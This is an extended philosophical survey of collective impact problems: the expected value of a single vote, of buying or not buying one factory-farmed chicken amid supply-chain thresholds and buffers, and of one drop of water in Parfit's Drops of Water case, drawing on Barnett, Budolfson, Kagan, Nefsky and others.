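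Barnett admits that he too sometimes feels his vote is pointless, and that the arithmetic does not entirely remove the feeling. But he argues that even someone who ignores very small chances must concede that the expected value of voting is often positive, which many philosophers had denied. Whether some chances are too small to count is discussed with the asteroid case.

### Brennan's financial wizard

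The best known of them is Jason Brennan. His encyclopedia entry, which Barnett quotes, reports general agreement that a typical vote for a good candidate is worth "far less than a millionth of a penny". His example is a candidate who is a financial wizard and whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the American election of 2004, and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting the candidate. The expected value of one vote for the candidate is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero.

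The number is correct if the voters are independent, like separate tosses of a slightly biased coin. But so many tosses leave almost no uncertainty about the total. The standard deviation of the wizard's share is about 0.0045 of a percentage point, so an expected share half a point above 50% is about 110 standard deviations from a tie. Brennan describes the election as close, but his model makes the result almost certain. Barnett calculates that the rival's chance of winning or tying is less than 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, which is about as likely as winning a million-ticket raffle with a single ticket 442 times in a row. If each voter's chance of choosing the wizard is exactly 50% instead, one vote is worth more than a million dollars.

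In a realistic forecast, though, some uncertainty remains however many people vote, because voters hear the same news and polls can be wrong about many of them in the same direction. Suppose the wizard still expects 50.5% but with a standard deviation of 2 points. The density at one half is then about 19, and each vote is worth about $5,200, or $2,600 after the correction for ties.

Barnett prefers not to rely on a particular curve. He says voting is worthwhile for a public-spirited person if the average citizen's benefit from electing the better candidate (b) is more than twice the cost of voting (c), and the chance of being decisive is at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens. The expected benefit is then at least ½ × 1/N × N × b = b/2, which is more than c.

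To show that the chance is often as high as 1/N, he makes two assumptions about the candidate who is ahead in the forecast:

- A result of exactly half the vote is at least as likely as any particular smaller share.
- If the leader does not win a majority, there is at least an even chance that they come within ten points of the opponent.

Suppose a million other people vote and the leader has a 10% chance of failing to win a majority. The second assumption implies that the leader has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as any other result in the range, by the first assumption, so its chance is at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or one in a million. More generally, if u is the chance of an upset, the chance of being decisive is at least 10u/N. For the race in which Lee expects 51% of the vote, u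 is about 31%, and Barnett's minimum is 3.1/N, well below the normal curve's 17.6/N.

For the wizard, even a 1/N chance of deciding the election makes one vote worth about $135. Barnett's argument does not cover landslides. The blog post *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out that it also doesn't apply directly to American states. A voter can decide a state whose electoral votes turn out not to be needed, and in many states the chance of an upset is far below 10%.

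### Forecasts with a dip in the middle

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accept that upsets are usually narrow. Barnett found that the polling leader came within ten points of winning in 11 of the 12 upsets in US Senate races between 2010 and 2018. But they doubt that a tie is always at least as likely as a clear upset. Suppose Lee is polling at 52%, and pollsters have either accounted for a hard-to-reach group of voters or missed them completely. Lee will get about 52% or about 48%, and 50% is less likely than either. A terrorist attack just before the election, or a religious leader who tells followers to switch, could also make a clear upset more likely than a tie.

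How much this matters depends on how accurate the forecast is otherwise. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to be centred on 52% or 48%, with a standard deviation of half a point in either case. The density at one half is then only 0.027, so with a million voters and $100 each, Ana's vote is worth about $2.70, even though the election is a toss-up. If the standard deviation is one point, the density is 5.4 and her vote is worth $540. So the objection is serious only if the polls are extremely accurate apart from one large error whose size Ana knows.

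Liron and Enoch show that large errors happen. In 2016, some polls included too few white voters without college degrees, and there was a late swing towards Trump. They say they don't know how often the resulting forecasts have a dip at one half. Barnett suggested to them that voters can rarely know about such a dip. They answer that uncertainty about the shape of a forecast may be different in kind from uncertainty about the result, and that a local voter may sometimes have better information. The second point is reasonable, but the first seems weaker. If Ana thinks there is an even chance of an error of anywhere from one to six points, the possibility of an error alone gives a density of about 10 at one half, so her forecast no longer has a dip there.

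### Which candidate is better?

Liron and Enoch report another objection to voting, from Brennan and Christopher Freiman, that a voter may be wrong about which candidate is better. This is often confused with the argument from small chances. If Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that Lee is better by $100 a person and a 40% chance that Lee is worse by the same amount, the expected value of a Lee victory is 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20 a person. Her vote is then worth $352 instead of $1,760, and it would be worth nothing if she thought the chances were 50% each.

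This can be a good reason to stay at home or to read more before voting. But it would apply just as much if Ana were choosing the president alone. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* objects that people who say a vote makes no difference tend to fall back on this argument when challenged, apparently without noticing that they have changed the subject.

### Recounts and courts

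One vote may seem unable to decide even a very close election, because a tie on the first count would lead to recounts and lawsuits, and officials or judges would choose the winner. In the 2000 presidential election, the official margin in Florida was 537 votes, and the U.S. Supreme Court ended the recount.

Chappell replies in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) that if enough small changes add up to a large one, a system that responds to the large change must sometimes respond to small ones. Nobody thinks a court would give the election to a candidate who had lost by a million votes, so extra votes must improve a candidate's chances somewhere between a clear defeat and a clear victory. Disputes can move the threshold or make it less sharp without removing it.

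Suppose the threshold is blurred, so that Lee certainly wins with a lead of 1,000 votes, certainly loses if 1,000 behind, and each extra vote in between raises Lee's chance of winning by 1/2,000. In the race where Lee expects 51% of a million votes, the margin has about a 1.76% chance of falling within this range. Ana's vote therefore improves Lee's chance of winning by 1.76% × 1/2,000, or about 1 in 114,000. Her vote would add the same amount, half of 1 in 57,000, if every count were perfect and a coin toss settled ties. With a blurred threshold, her vote is much more likely to matter a little and can no longer decide the election by itself, but its expected impact is the same.

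If the disputed range is very wide, the threshold may move to a vote share that is less likely to occur. Suppose that officials loyal to Marsh could overturn any Lee victory by less than five points. Lee would then need 52.5% of the vote, where the density is 15.1 instead of 17.6, and Ana's expected benefit would fall from $1,760 to about $1,510. If they could overturn a victory of any size, there would be no threshold, and her vote could not help elect Lee.

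## Buying one chicken: thresholds, averages and spare stock

Someone deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken faces many thresholds, unlike a voter in the simplest kind of election, who faces one. The shopper also has no polls to help estimate how close any threshold is. The supermarket orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a processing plant, and the plant contracts with farms. Most of them order in batches, so buying one chicken more or less will usually leave every order unchanged.

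The philosophers in this debate mostly assume that a chicken suffers far more on a factory farm than anyone gains by eating it. They disagree about whether one purchase can be expected to cause any of that suffering.

### The triggering argument

Peter Singer argued in 1980 that it can, and Alastair Norcross and Kagan later gave versions of the same argument, all of which Budolfson quotes. Norcross's version, from 2004, runs as follows:

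1. In the United States 250 million people eat chicken. Each eats 25 a year on average, which makes 6.25 billion chickens.
2. If one of these people gave up chicken, the industry would not respond. If they all did, it would breed 6.25 billion fewer birds a year. So some number of people, far short of 250 million, must be enough to make it respond.
3. Suppose the number is 10,000. Each time another 10,000 people give up chicken, the industry breeds 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 fewer birds a year.
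4. Somebody who gives up chicken therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the person who completes such a group.
5. The expected effect is 1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25 chickens a year, which is exactly the number that person has stopped eating.

Norcross admits that 10,000 is a guess, but the number cancels out when calculating the expected number of birds spared, much as the size of the electorate did for a voter. If the industry responded only to groups of 100,000, each person would have a tenth of the chance of sparing ten times as many birds. Singer says that a utilitarian should see no difference between saving ten chickens a year for certain and having a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000.

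Step 4 assumes that the next person to give up chicken is as likely to be the 10,000th in a group, who reaches the threshold, as to be at any other position. Kagan makes the same assumption about single purchases. If the butcher orders another T chickens after every T purchases, Kagan puts his own chance of triggering an order at 1 in T. This is the 1/n shortcut from the food bank example, and Budolfson objects to it here for the same reason.

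### Richard's paper T-shirts

In Budolfson's counterexample, a man called Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. They cost almost nothing to make and he doesn't mind waste, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. A neighbour buys the unsold shirts for roughly what they cost to make and burns them in his stove. The paper is too thin for any shirt to last into the next month. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one.

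So there is a threshold, and crossing it would add 5,000 shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 shirts, for an expected effect of one shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales history can tell that he will almost certainly sell far fewer than 18,000. Suppose the forecast for this month is a normal distribution centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about 1 in 80 billion, and one more purchase adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt in expectation. Still, the average effect is more than one shirt per purchase, since Richard prints 20,000 to sell about 15,000.

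Budolfson's critics accept this example, but they deny that a supermarket's customers know anything comparable.

### Spare stock in real supply chains

Budolfson thinks the meat trade resembles Richard's business more than one might expect. Some meat goes out of date on the shelf or in a wholesaler's locker, and its owners sell it to dog food plants or to firms that turn it into animal feed. This slack is a buffer that can absorb a small change in sales before the next firm in the chain notices. Budolfson says the buffers' reliability matters more than their size. If every stage is sure to have some slack, the chance that one purchase affects the farm is nearly infinitesimal, like the chance of casting the decisive vote when one candidate has a dependable lead.

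He also thinks farms would barely react even if the effect of a purchase reached them. Suppose one purchase of beef somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever the market pays. If conditions turn bad, they may feed the herd less. Ranchers who lease government land collectively use up a fixed number of grazing permits. On this account, purchases rarely change anything, and when one does, the effect is too small to make up for how rarely it happens.

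Some buffers, however, act as thresholds. The economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, discuss an egg producer who restocks a local warehouse only when it is nearly empty. Most purchases then have no effect on the producer, but one of them triggers a delivery large enough to fill the warehouse. Other buffers stay the same size whatever people buy, because getting rid of the waste would cost more than it saved. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, illustrate this with two invented shops. Frugalmart orders the number of chickens it expects to sell next month, while ProdigalCo orders the number it expects to sell plus a thousand. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but an extra sale changes each shop's next order by the same amount.

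Buffers can put thresholds further apart. Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, says that Kagan has already allowed for this, since a purchase that is less likely to trigger a change triggers a bigger one if it does. Hedden thinks Budolfson's rancher example shows only that the effects are small in the short term. Lower profits this year leave a rancher with less to spend on cattle next year, and may persuade somebody to raise sheep instead.

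Hedden argues that the expected effect would be close to zero only if the shopper had detailed evidence about how many chickens other people will buy and exactly how the buffers work. Budolfson stipulates both facts in the case of Richard. In the chicken trade, even industry experts could not say roughly where the thresholds are. Hedden concedes that no argument could prove in advance that the expected effect is large, because its size always depends on the buyer's evidence.

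Hedden notes in a footnote that a shopper might know neither the threshold nor the likely sales, but still know that the owner keeps them far apart, as Richard does. In that case, the shopper's ignorance would not help the triggering argument. Hedden sees little reason to expect this of an industry with many independent producers, none of which controls total output. The cost of waste also makes it unlikely. Richard can afford to print 5,000 surplus shirts a month because they cost him almost nothing. Margins in farming and food retail are low, as McMullen and Halteman note, and a firm that regularly sold a quarter of its chickens for dog food would soon go out of business.

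### How far production falls

Production responds to large changes in demand, and economists can estimate how without knowing where any threshold is. Isaacs and colleagues report that as the average American ate more chicken and the population grew, the number of broiler eggs hatched in the United States rose from 8.32 billion in 1997 to 9.62 billion in 2017. When restaurant sales collapsed early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one processor was smashing 750,000 unhatched eggs a week.

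Production usually falls by less than the drop in purchases, though. If some people stop buying chicken, its price falls and others buy more. The size of this rebound depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which farms cut production when the price falls by 1%, and the elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which the remaining customers increase their purchases. Suppose people buy 100 fewer chickens. The price drops until the farms' cuts and the other customers' extra purchases together account for all 100, so in the simplest model

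fall in production per chicken not bought = s ÷ (s + d).

If farms respond three times as strongly to the price as customers do, production falls by 75 chickens and other people eat the remaining 25. If farms didn't respond at all, production would not fall.

Isaacs and colleagues use an estimate of 0.76 for chicken from the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk. By that estimate, if people bought a million fewer chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 fewer.

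McMullen and Halteman expect the figure to be close to one in the long run, by which they mean six months to a year, and they apply the same reasoning to eggs and dairy. Most farms absorb a fall in price and carry on, as Budolfson says, but in a competitive industry some are always on the verge of leaving, and a small fall in price or a delay before the next flock arrives can make one leave. In time the price returns to the cost of production, so the lower price that attracted other customers disappears. In the formula, s becomes very large compared with d. *How much does consumption affect production?* also argues for a long-run ratio of roughly one to one. McMullen and Halteman admit that the long-run elasticity of supply is hard to measure and that accurate studies of particular industries are lacking, so their figure rests mainly on theory.

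They also roughly estimate the size of the last threshold in the chain. A large American chicken farm produces about 329,000 birds a year, or 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a farm's next flock by one day, a purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. This again assumes that the buyer is as likely to be at the threshold as anywhere else.

An elasticity for one product also leaves out some effects. McMullen and Halteman cite an estimate that 16% of laying hens produce eggs for hatcheries rather than for people to eat, so raising fewer chickens means keeping fewer of these hens too. McMullen and Halteman add that growth in the number of vegetarians encourages shops and restaurants to offer more alternatives, which makes it easier for other people to give up meat.

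### From a million chickens to one

Suppose a million extra purchases, scattered over the country in one week, would add 760,000 chickens. Does one purchase add about 0.76 of a chicken? Isaacs and colleagues begin by imagining the million purchases one after another. The expected effects of these purchases must add up to 760,000, so they can't all be less than 0.76. If Ana's purchase has an expected effect near zero, some of the others must have expected effects above 0.76.

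A worker who knows her shop's ordering policy and monthly sales might be able to tell that buying a pack of chicken breasts there is especially unlikely to change anything. But most shoppers have no reason to think their purchase is less effective than other people's. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that a million extra chickens in one week would come to fewer than three per supermarket, when an average supermarket sells meat from more than a thousand in that time. It would be strange if three more sales in Ana's shop, or thousands of sales in distant towns, turned a purchase with almost no expected effect into one with a large effect.

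Their second argument doesn't require purchases to be alike. Production might respond to consumption in large, irregular jumps, but a shopper doesn't know how many chickens Americans will buy this year and so can't tell how close the next jump is. Their example uses a forecast centred on 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. They calculate that if a million extra purchases can be expected to add 760,000 chickens, one extra purchase can be expected to add at least 0.68, wherever the jumps are.

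Budolfson could question the starting point, since an effect that economists have measured for bigger changes might not appear in a change of a million. The table keeps the same forecast without assuming that the effect holds at that size. In the table, production changes only at evenly spaced thresholds, each time by 0.76 of the distance between them.

| Distance between thresholds | Expected effect if the forecast is centred midway between two thresholds | Expected effect if it is centred on a threshold |
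|---|---|---|
| 1 million chickens | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 20 million | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 40 million | 0.33 | 1.21 |
| 60 million | 0.04 | 1.82 |
| 100 million | 0.00002 | 3.03 |

Budolfson is right about a shopper who knows that she is in the middle column of the last two rows. A shopper who doesn't know where the thresholds are should expect 0.76 in every row, because she may be close to a threshold. The forecast has a standard deviation of only about 0.1% of the total, which is much more precise than most shoppers' knowledge. If the standard deviation were 1%, the distances in the first column would be ten times as large, and producers would have to ignore changes of hundreds of millions of chickens before the effect of one purchase became negligible.

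Budolfson also says that the signal from a single purchase will almost certainly be lost before it reaches the farm. Isaacs and colleagues reply by imagining a shop that sends its orders to the wholesaler by carrier pigeon, and a wholesaler that forwards them to the farm by skywriting. Each method works 10% of the time, so only one change in a hundred reaches the farm. These losses would divide the expected effect of one purchase by a hundred, but they would also divide the expected effect per chicken of a million purchases by a hundred. If a million purchases do change production by roughly that many chickens, the chance of a single signal getting through can't be infinitesimal. This seems to me the strongest reply to the idea that a long supply chain makes one purchase useless, because it uses the effect of many purchases to measure how much the chain loses.

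### When less than one chicken is enough

The argument against buying a chicken can work even if a purchase adds less than one chicken, on average, to the number raised. Norcross (2020), in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, supposes that waste and other complications reduce the expected effect to a twentieth of a chicken, which he thinks is far lower than anything his critics have shown. Broiler chickens live for about six weeks, so a twentieth of a life is just over two days. To justify the purchase, the buyer would still have to think that the pleasure of eating a whole chicken outweighs two days of suffering on a factory farm. Hedden says that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken would be enough for the argument to work.

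The figure may not be that low even in an example designed to resemble Richard's business. The philosopher Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens a month and sells just under 20 million chicken sandwiches. It keeps its order the same while sales stay between 19.9 and 20 million, as they have every month for ten years. If sales fall below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens the next month. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, still adds more than 0.08 of a chicken in expectation. They concede that a longer record of steady sales would lower the figure.

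In some cases the chance that a purchase makes a difference is zero. Norcross discusses an example by John Harris and Richard Galvin, in which somebody buys the last chicken sandwich at a Wendy's in Arizona at three in the morning, seconds before closing. If the buyer could be certain that the sale would not affect any future order or anyone's future behaviour, concern for chickens would give them no reason to refuse the sandwich. Norcross doubts that he has ever been in that position, and thinks people often mistake a very small chance for no chance at all.

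*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* judges that attempts to show individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive, and *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016) concludes that a person's purchases probably make no direct difference. Isaacs and colleagues agree that most purchases probably change nothing. But a buyer with a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds still has an expected effect of one bird, despite being 99.9% likely to affect none. To defend the inefficacy argument, one would have to show that the chance is far too small for the size of the possible effect to make up for it.

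### Buffers and the number of people willing to act

Chappell replies differently, allowing that the buffers might be too large for one person to matter. He compares two numbers. B is how many people would have to change what they buy to use up the buffer and cross the next threshold. C is how many would be willing to change if morality required it.

If B is larger than C, the willing people can't change production even by acting together. Suppose a wholesaler will cancel a weekly order of 1,000 chickens only if 1,000 customers stop buying one chicken a week, and only 300 people in the area would ever consider stopping. Neither the 300 as a group nor any one of them has a reason to stop for the chickens' sake. They would not jointly regret following a moral theory that excuses each of them from stopping.

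If C is at least as large as B, Chappell thinks nobody has special reason to be confident that the buffer will hold. Suppose 1,500 people are willing to stop, and each thinks that any number of the others, from none to all 1,499, is equally likely to stop. The chance that exactly 999 others stop is 1 in 1,500. Each person who stops therefore spares an expected 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or two-thirds, of a chicken a week.

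The second half of the argument depends on that uncertainty. If each of the 1,500 knew that all the others would keep buying chicken, each would be right to think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, even though together they could have spared 1,000 chickens a week. This is the each/we dilemma of the two shooters, and having enough willing people doesn't remove it. They also need reason to think that others will act, which they could give one another by agreeing to stop together.

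## One pint of water for ten thousand people: can an effect be too small to count?

One extra chicken purchase will probably change nothing, but it might trigger an order for hundreds of birds. Some collective impact cases don't seem to contain any such trigger. The best known is Parfit's Drops of Water. As *What Is the Point of Helping?* retells it, a large number of wounded people are suffering in the desert, and an equally large number of altruists each have a pint of water. A cart will carry whatever they pour into it to the wounded, who will share it equally. Nefsky's version has ten thousand wounded people and ten thousand altruists.

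If all ten thousand people pour in their water, everyone in the desert gets a pint and stops suffering. Suppose Ana has one of those pints. Divided among ten thousand thirsty people, it gives each of them about a twentieth of a millilitre, or one drop. However much a thirsty person has already drunk, it is hard to believe that one more drop would change how they feel. If it changes nothing for any of them, Ana might as well use her pint to water her garden.

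Parfit's Harmless Torturers case has the same structure, with pain in place of relief. Parfit describes a thousand victims, but Kagan uses a simpler version with one, who is wired to a machine with a thousand switches. A different person controls each switch. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to notice, however many are already on, but with all of them on he is in agony.

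If no single switch changes how the victim feels, the reply from small chances doesn't apply. And if a torturer slightly enjoys flipping the switch, flipping it even has positive expected value.

One answer is to count effects that nobody feels, as Parfit does. Under Glover's version, the Principle of Divisibility, if it takes a hundred acts to cause a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, finds Glover's argument for the principle weak because it only points to the unpleasant consequences of rejecting it. Kagan allows that some harms may be imperceptible if there is more to a good life than experience. He doubts that pain can be one of them, because pain is bad for how it feels, and an increase that isn't felt hardly seems to be an increase.

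In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett gives the name No Small Improvement to the disputed claim that adding or removing one drop of water can never make a thirsty person's suffering better or worse. If the claim is true, Ana's pint does not relieve anyone's suffering.

### One switch at a time

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, Norcross, and later Kagan all argued that no claim of this kind can be true. Kagan's version runs as follows:

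1. With no switches on, the victim is in no pain. If someone asked him whether he was in pain, he would say no.
2. Suppose that no switch ever changes how he feels. With one switch on, he would then give the same answer.
3. With two switches on, he would give the same answer as with one, and so on up the series.
4. So with all thousand on, he would still say no.
5. But with all thousand on he is in agony and would say yes. At least one switch must therefore change how he feels.

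The argument works for water too. If no drop ever made a difference, a traveller with a full pint would describe her thirst exactly as she did when her canteen was empty.

Kagan expects the victim's answer to change gradually rather than jump from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". The victim might begin to hesitate, or occasionally mention very mild discomfort. At one setting he might report discomfort ten times out of a hundred, and at the next, eleven times. An experimenter would need roughly 15,000 reports at each setting to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Two neighbouring settings might also feel the same when the victim compares them directly, but different when he compares each with no current. Kagan concludes that every collective impact case is a trigger case, though in some of them many acts are triggers and each triggers very little.

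### Nefsky's reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) uses the example of a heap of wheat. Adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into a heap. One grain is not a heap, so two grains are not, and repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that no number of grains is a heap.

Few people would take this as proof that some particular grain makes the heap. Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that he had made much the same inference about pain. According to Barnett, Nefsky finds two arguments in the step-by-step reasoning. The first is that if no drop reduces the suffering, a whole pint can't. It is only about suffering, and she says it treats a sorites argument as proof that there are no vague boundaries. The second relies on what the sufferer would say. His answers must change at some point, but she asks why a change in his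 answers should be a perfect guide to a change in his sensations.

Spiekermann takes her side and describes how the reports might go. At some setting the victim says that he is in pain, though he said he was not at the previous setting, and also that the two settings feel the same. He need not be mistaken, because "feels the same as" may not be transitive. A could feel the same as B, and B the same as C, even though A and C feel different. Similarly, two patches of very similar colour can look identical side by side, even though a long enough row of such patches runs from green to orange.

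Kagan says his argument doesn't affect the sorites paradox. He thinks one more grain need not turn a non-heap into a heap, but that somewhere in the series a grain must make a perceptible difference. This answers the objection that he has given a vague word a sharp boundary, but not the worry about reports. The two sides seem to me roughly even on that worry. It would be odd for somebody to report discomfort more often when his experience hadn't changed, but that doesn't establish the impossibility Kagan claims to have shown.

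### Barnett's two free lunches

Barnett tries to refute No Small Improvement without using a long chain of comparisons or asking anyone how they feel. In both arguments, he moves water from many people to one, apparently without making anybody worse off.

He calls the first Optimization. Ten thousand travellers have empty canteens, each of which holds a pint, or ten thousand drops. An aid worker has 5,000 pints to share out. Suppose she finds a distribution that relieves at least as much suffering as any other, then takes one drop back from everyone who has any. By No Small Improvement, nobody is worse off. Since no canteen holds more than a pint, at least 5,000 people must have some water, so she collects at least 5,000 drops, or half a pint. She gives this to one traveller who needs it. One person is now better off and nobody is worse off, which contradicts the assumption that no distribution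 could relieve more suffering than the one she started with.

The same method would improve any distribution, so if No Small Improvement is true, no distribution is best. Barnett admits that a defender of the principle could accept this. Someone who thinks that a drop never matters may well think suffering is too imprecise for there to be a best distribution.

The second argument, Staircase, does not assume that there is a best distribution. The ten thousand travellers come to a staircase with ten thousand steps, and one traveller stands on each. Each step has a canteen, which holds one drop on the first step, two on the second, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom proposes that she move to the top and everyone else move down one step. Each of the other 9,999 would lose one drop, so by No Small Improvement none of them would suffer more.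 She would go from one drop to a pint and suffer much less, so total suffering would have to fall.

But there is still one traveller with one drop, one with two, and so on. If the travellers all feel thirst in the same way, rearranging them cannot change the total suffering. The new traveller at the bottom could make the same proposal, and so could the next. After ten thousand moves everyone would be back on their original step, yet the total would supposedly have fallen ten thousand times.

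Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021) turn this circle into a stricter argument in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*. They use three people and assume, for simplicity, that one drop never makes a difference but two always do.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 drops | 2 drops | 1 drop |
| Bob | 2 drops | 1 drop | 3 drops |
| Carla | 1 drop | 3 drops | 2 drops |

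From the first outcome to the second, Carla gains two drops while Alice and Bob lose one each, so the second contains less suffering. For the same reason, the third contains less than the second, and the first less than the third. A defender of No Small Improvement who accepts all this has to say that X can contain less suffering than Y, and Y less than Z, even though X doesn't contain less than Z. This is much harder to accept than the claim that two patches of colour look alike.

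### Could a group suffer more when none of its members does?

Both versions of the staircase depend on the principle that if one person's suffering falls and no one else's changes, the total falls. Carlson and colleagues call this principle Pareto. Barnett finds it hard to see how anyone could deny it, but Carlson and colleagues think someone could, by holding that a group's suffering can change even when no member's does.

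Other states of mind seem to work that way. A committee may be confused because its members disagree. If one of them, Carla, becomes more sure of her opinion, the committee may become more confused although no member does. If suffering were similar, the 9,999 people who each lose a drop could suffer more as a group, and this would cancel the gain to the person who moves to the top. Ana would also have a reason to pour even if no drop helped any individual traveller, since her pint could reduce the suffering of the travellers as a group.

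The comparison with the committee is not very convincing. The members are confused as a group because of how their beliefs fit or fail to fit together, and ten thousand people who are each thirsty alone have no obvious equivalent. Carlson and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't need Pareto for large groups. Suppose Dee and Ed are the only sufferers and 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever affects how much a person suffers.

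| | Start | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 500 drops | 600 drops | 501 drops |
| Ed | 500 drops | 401 drops | 501 drops |

In the first change, Dee gains 100 drops, which helps her, and Ed loses 99, which makes no difference to him. In the second, Ed gains 100 and Dee loses 99. Each change reduces the pair's suffering, so they must suffer less after both changes. Yet each has only one drop more than at the start. If 100 drops is the least that can help a person, it would be very strange if one drop each could help two people.

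A defender may reply that the limit is vague. Carlson and colleagues therefore suppose that fewer than 90 drops definitely make no difference, more than 110 definitely do, and anything in between is unclear. Suppose two people have 500 drops each. One gains 111 drops while the other loses 89, and then they swap roles, so both end up with 522. Each change was a definite improvement, but together they gave each person only 22 more drops, which is definitely too few to help.

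This version works only if the unclear range is fairly narrow, as they say in a footnote. Suppose it ran from 10 drops to 110. Each person would then have to gain 111 drops and lose 9, finishing with 602. That net gain of 102 is inside the unclear range, so there is no contradiction. Nobody knows how wide the range is for thirst, so the argument is strong against someone who believes the limit is almost sharp but weaker against someone who believes it is very blurred.

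### From some drop to Ana's pint

Barnett concludes that Ana has a simple reason to pour: if she doesn't, the travellers will suffer more. Carlson and colleagues reply that he has not shown this. If No Small Improvement is false, at least one drop between the first and the ten-thousandth makes a difference, but it may not be Ana's. They add that if equal suffering is transitive, there is at least one such drop in every range over which suffering falls. If 100 drops slightly reduce somebody's suffering, for instance, at least one of them reduces it.

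This weaker conclusion is enough to bring back the reply from chances. Suppose that each traveller's relief comes in ten equal stages, at unknown points between an empty canteen and a full one. Suppose also that Ana has no idea how many of the other 9,999 people will pour, and treats every number from none to all of them as equally likely. Her drop then has a 10 in 10,000 chance of completing a stage for any one traveller. Ten thousand travellers each get a drop, so she can expect to move ten of them up a stage, which is as much relief in total as one person would get from a whole pint.

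Ana's chance of helping anybody depends on how similar the travellers are. If the stages come at independent points for each traveller, the chance that her pint helps nobody is only about 1 in 22,000. If the travellers are all exactly alike, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping all ten thousand at once and otherwise helps no one. The expected relief is the same either way. So giving a drop to each of ten thousand people need not be as unlikely to make a difference as casting a vote, and Ana may be almost certain to help someone, though she can never find out whom.

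### Ten thousand drops or one pint

Barnett uses an argument of Parfit's to test the idea that a whole pint for one thirsty person matters more than a drop each for ten thousand, even if the two gifts relieve equal amounts of suffering. Suppose we add an extra traveller, and an extra step with an empty canteen at the bottom of the staircase. The travellers could stand in alphabetical order, with Aaron at the top and Zoe at the bottom. Or everyone else could move down a step and Zoe could go to the top. The second arrangement gives Zoe a whole pint more than the first, and each of the other ten thousand a drop less. If concentrated help matters more, the second must be better. But both arrangements have exactly one traveller on each step, so it is difficult to see why anyone should prefer the second.

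The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve answers that a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if a person could permissibly satisfy her own weaker claim instead of someone else's stronger one. Nobody may keep one drop for herself if doing so deprives someone else of a pint. Claims to a drop therefore don't count against Zoe's, however many there are. But Barnett notes that putting Zoe at the top would no longer be preferable if any arrangement of travellers were possible, rather than just these two, and he leaves the question open.

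Voorhoeve's rule wouldn't excuse Ana from pouring, because she doesn't need the water and nobody with a stronger claim is asking for it. The rule would matter if she met one very thirsty person on her way to the cart.

### When no fact settles which drop helps

*Do tiny contributions make a difference?* (2022), a reply to Barnett in the journal *Analysis*, rejects both No Small Improvement and Barnett's view that tiny contributions make a difference. It argues instead that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a drop helps.

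This could easily be confused with not knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes borderline questions whose answer nobody has the means to find from those that are themselves incomplete. No investigation can establish the minimum number of grains in a heap. If the effect of a drop is like that, Ana can't treat it like an uncounted vote, because there may be no fact for her to be uncertain about.

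In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) argues that the leading theories of vagueness all still imply a threshold. The epistemic view holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Supervaluationism counts a statement as true if it is true on every way of making its vague words precise. Each way puts the boundary at some drop, so "some drop makes the difference" is true, even though this isn't true of any particular drop. Three-valued logic allows statements to be neither true nor false, but there is still a first drop at which "she is in pain" stops being true.

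But Gunnemyr thinks this doesn't rescue Kagan's argument, because people may be unable to perceive such a threshold. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may not matter. Kagan could insist that "cannot perceive the difference between" is transitive, or that people can always tell two neighbouring states apart by comparing each with a third. Gunnemyr finds both assumptions doubtful.

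Whether indeterminacy removes Ana's reason depends on how much she knows about the others. Suppose she expects between 6,000 and 6,999 of them to pour and thinks each number equally likely. Her drop could then be any drop from the 6,001st to the 7,000th. On any precise definition of "suffers less", the effects of those thousand drops on a traveller must add up to the difference between having 6,000 drops and having 7,000. The expected effect of Ana's drop is therefore a thousandth of that difference for each of ten thousand people. This is the same total relief as giving ten people an extra thousand drops each, which would also take exactly one pint. The expected relief is determinate even though it is indeterminate which drop would help, and Ana needs to be sure only that 7,000 drops are better than 6,000.

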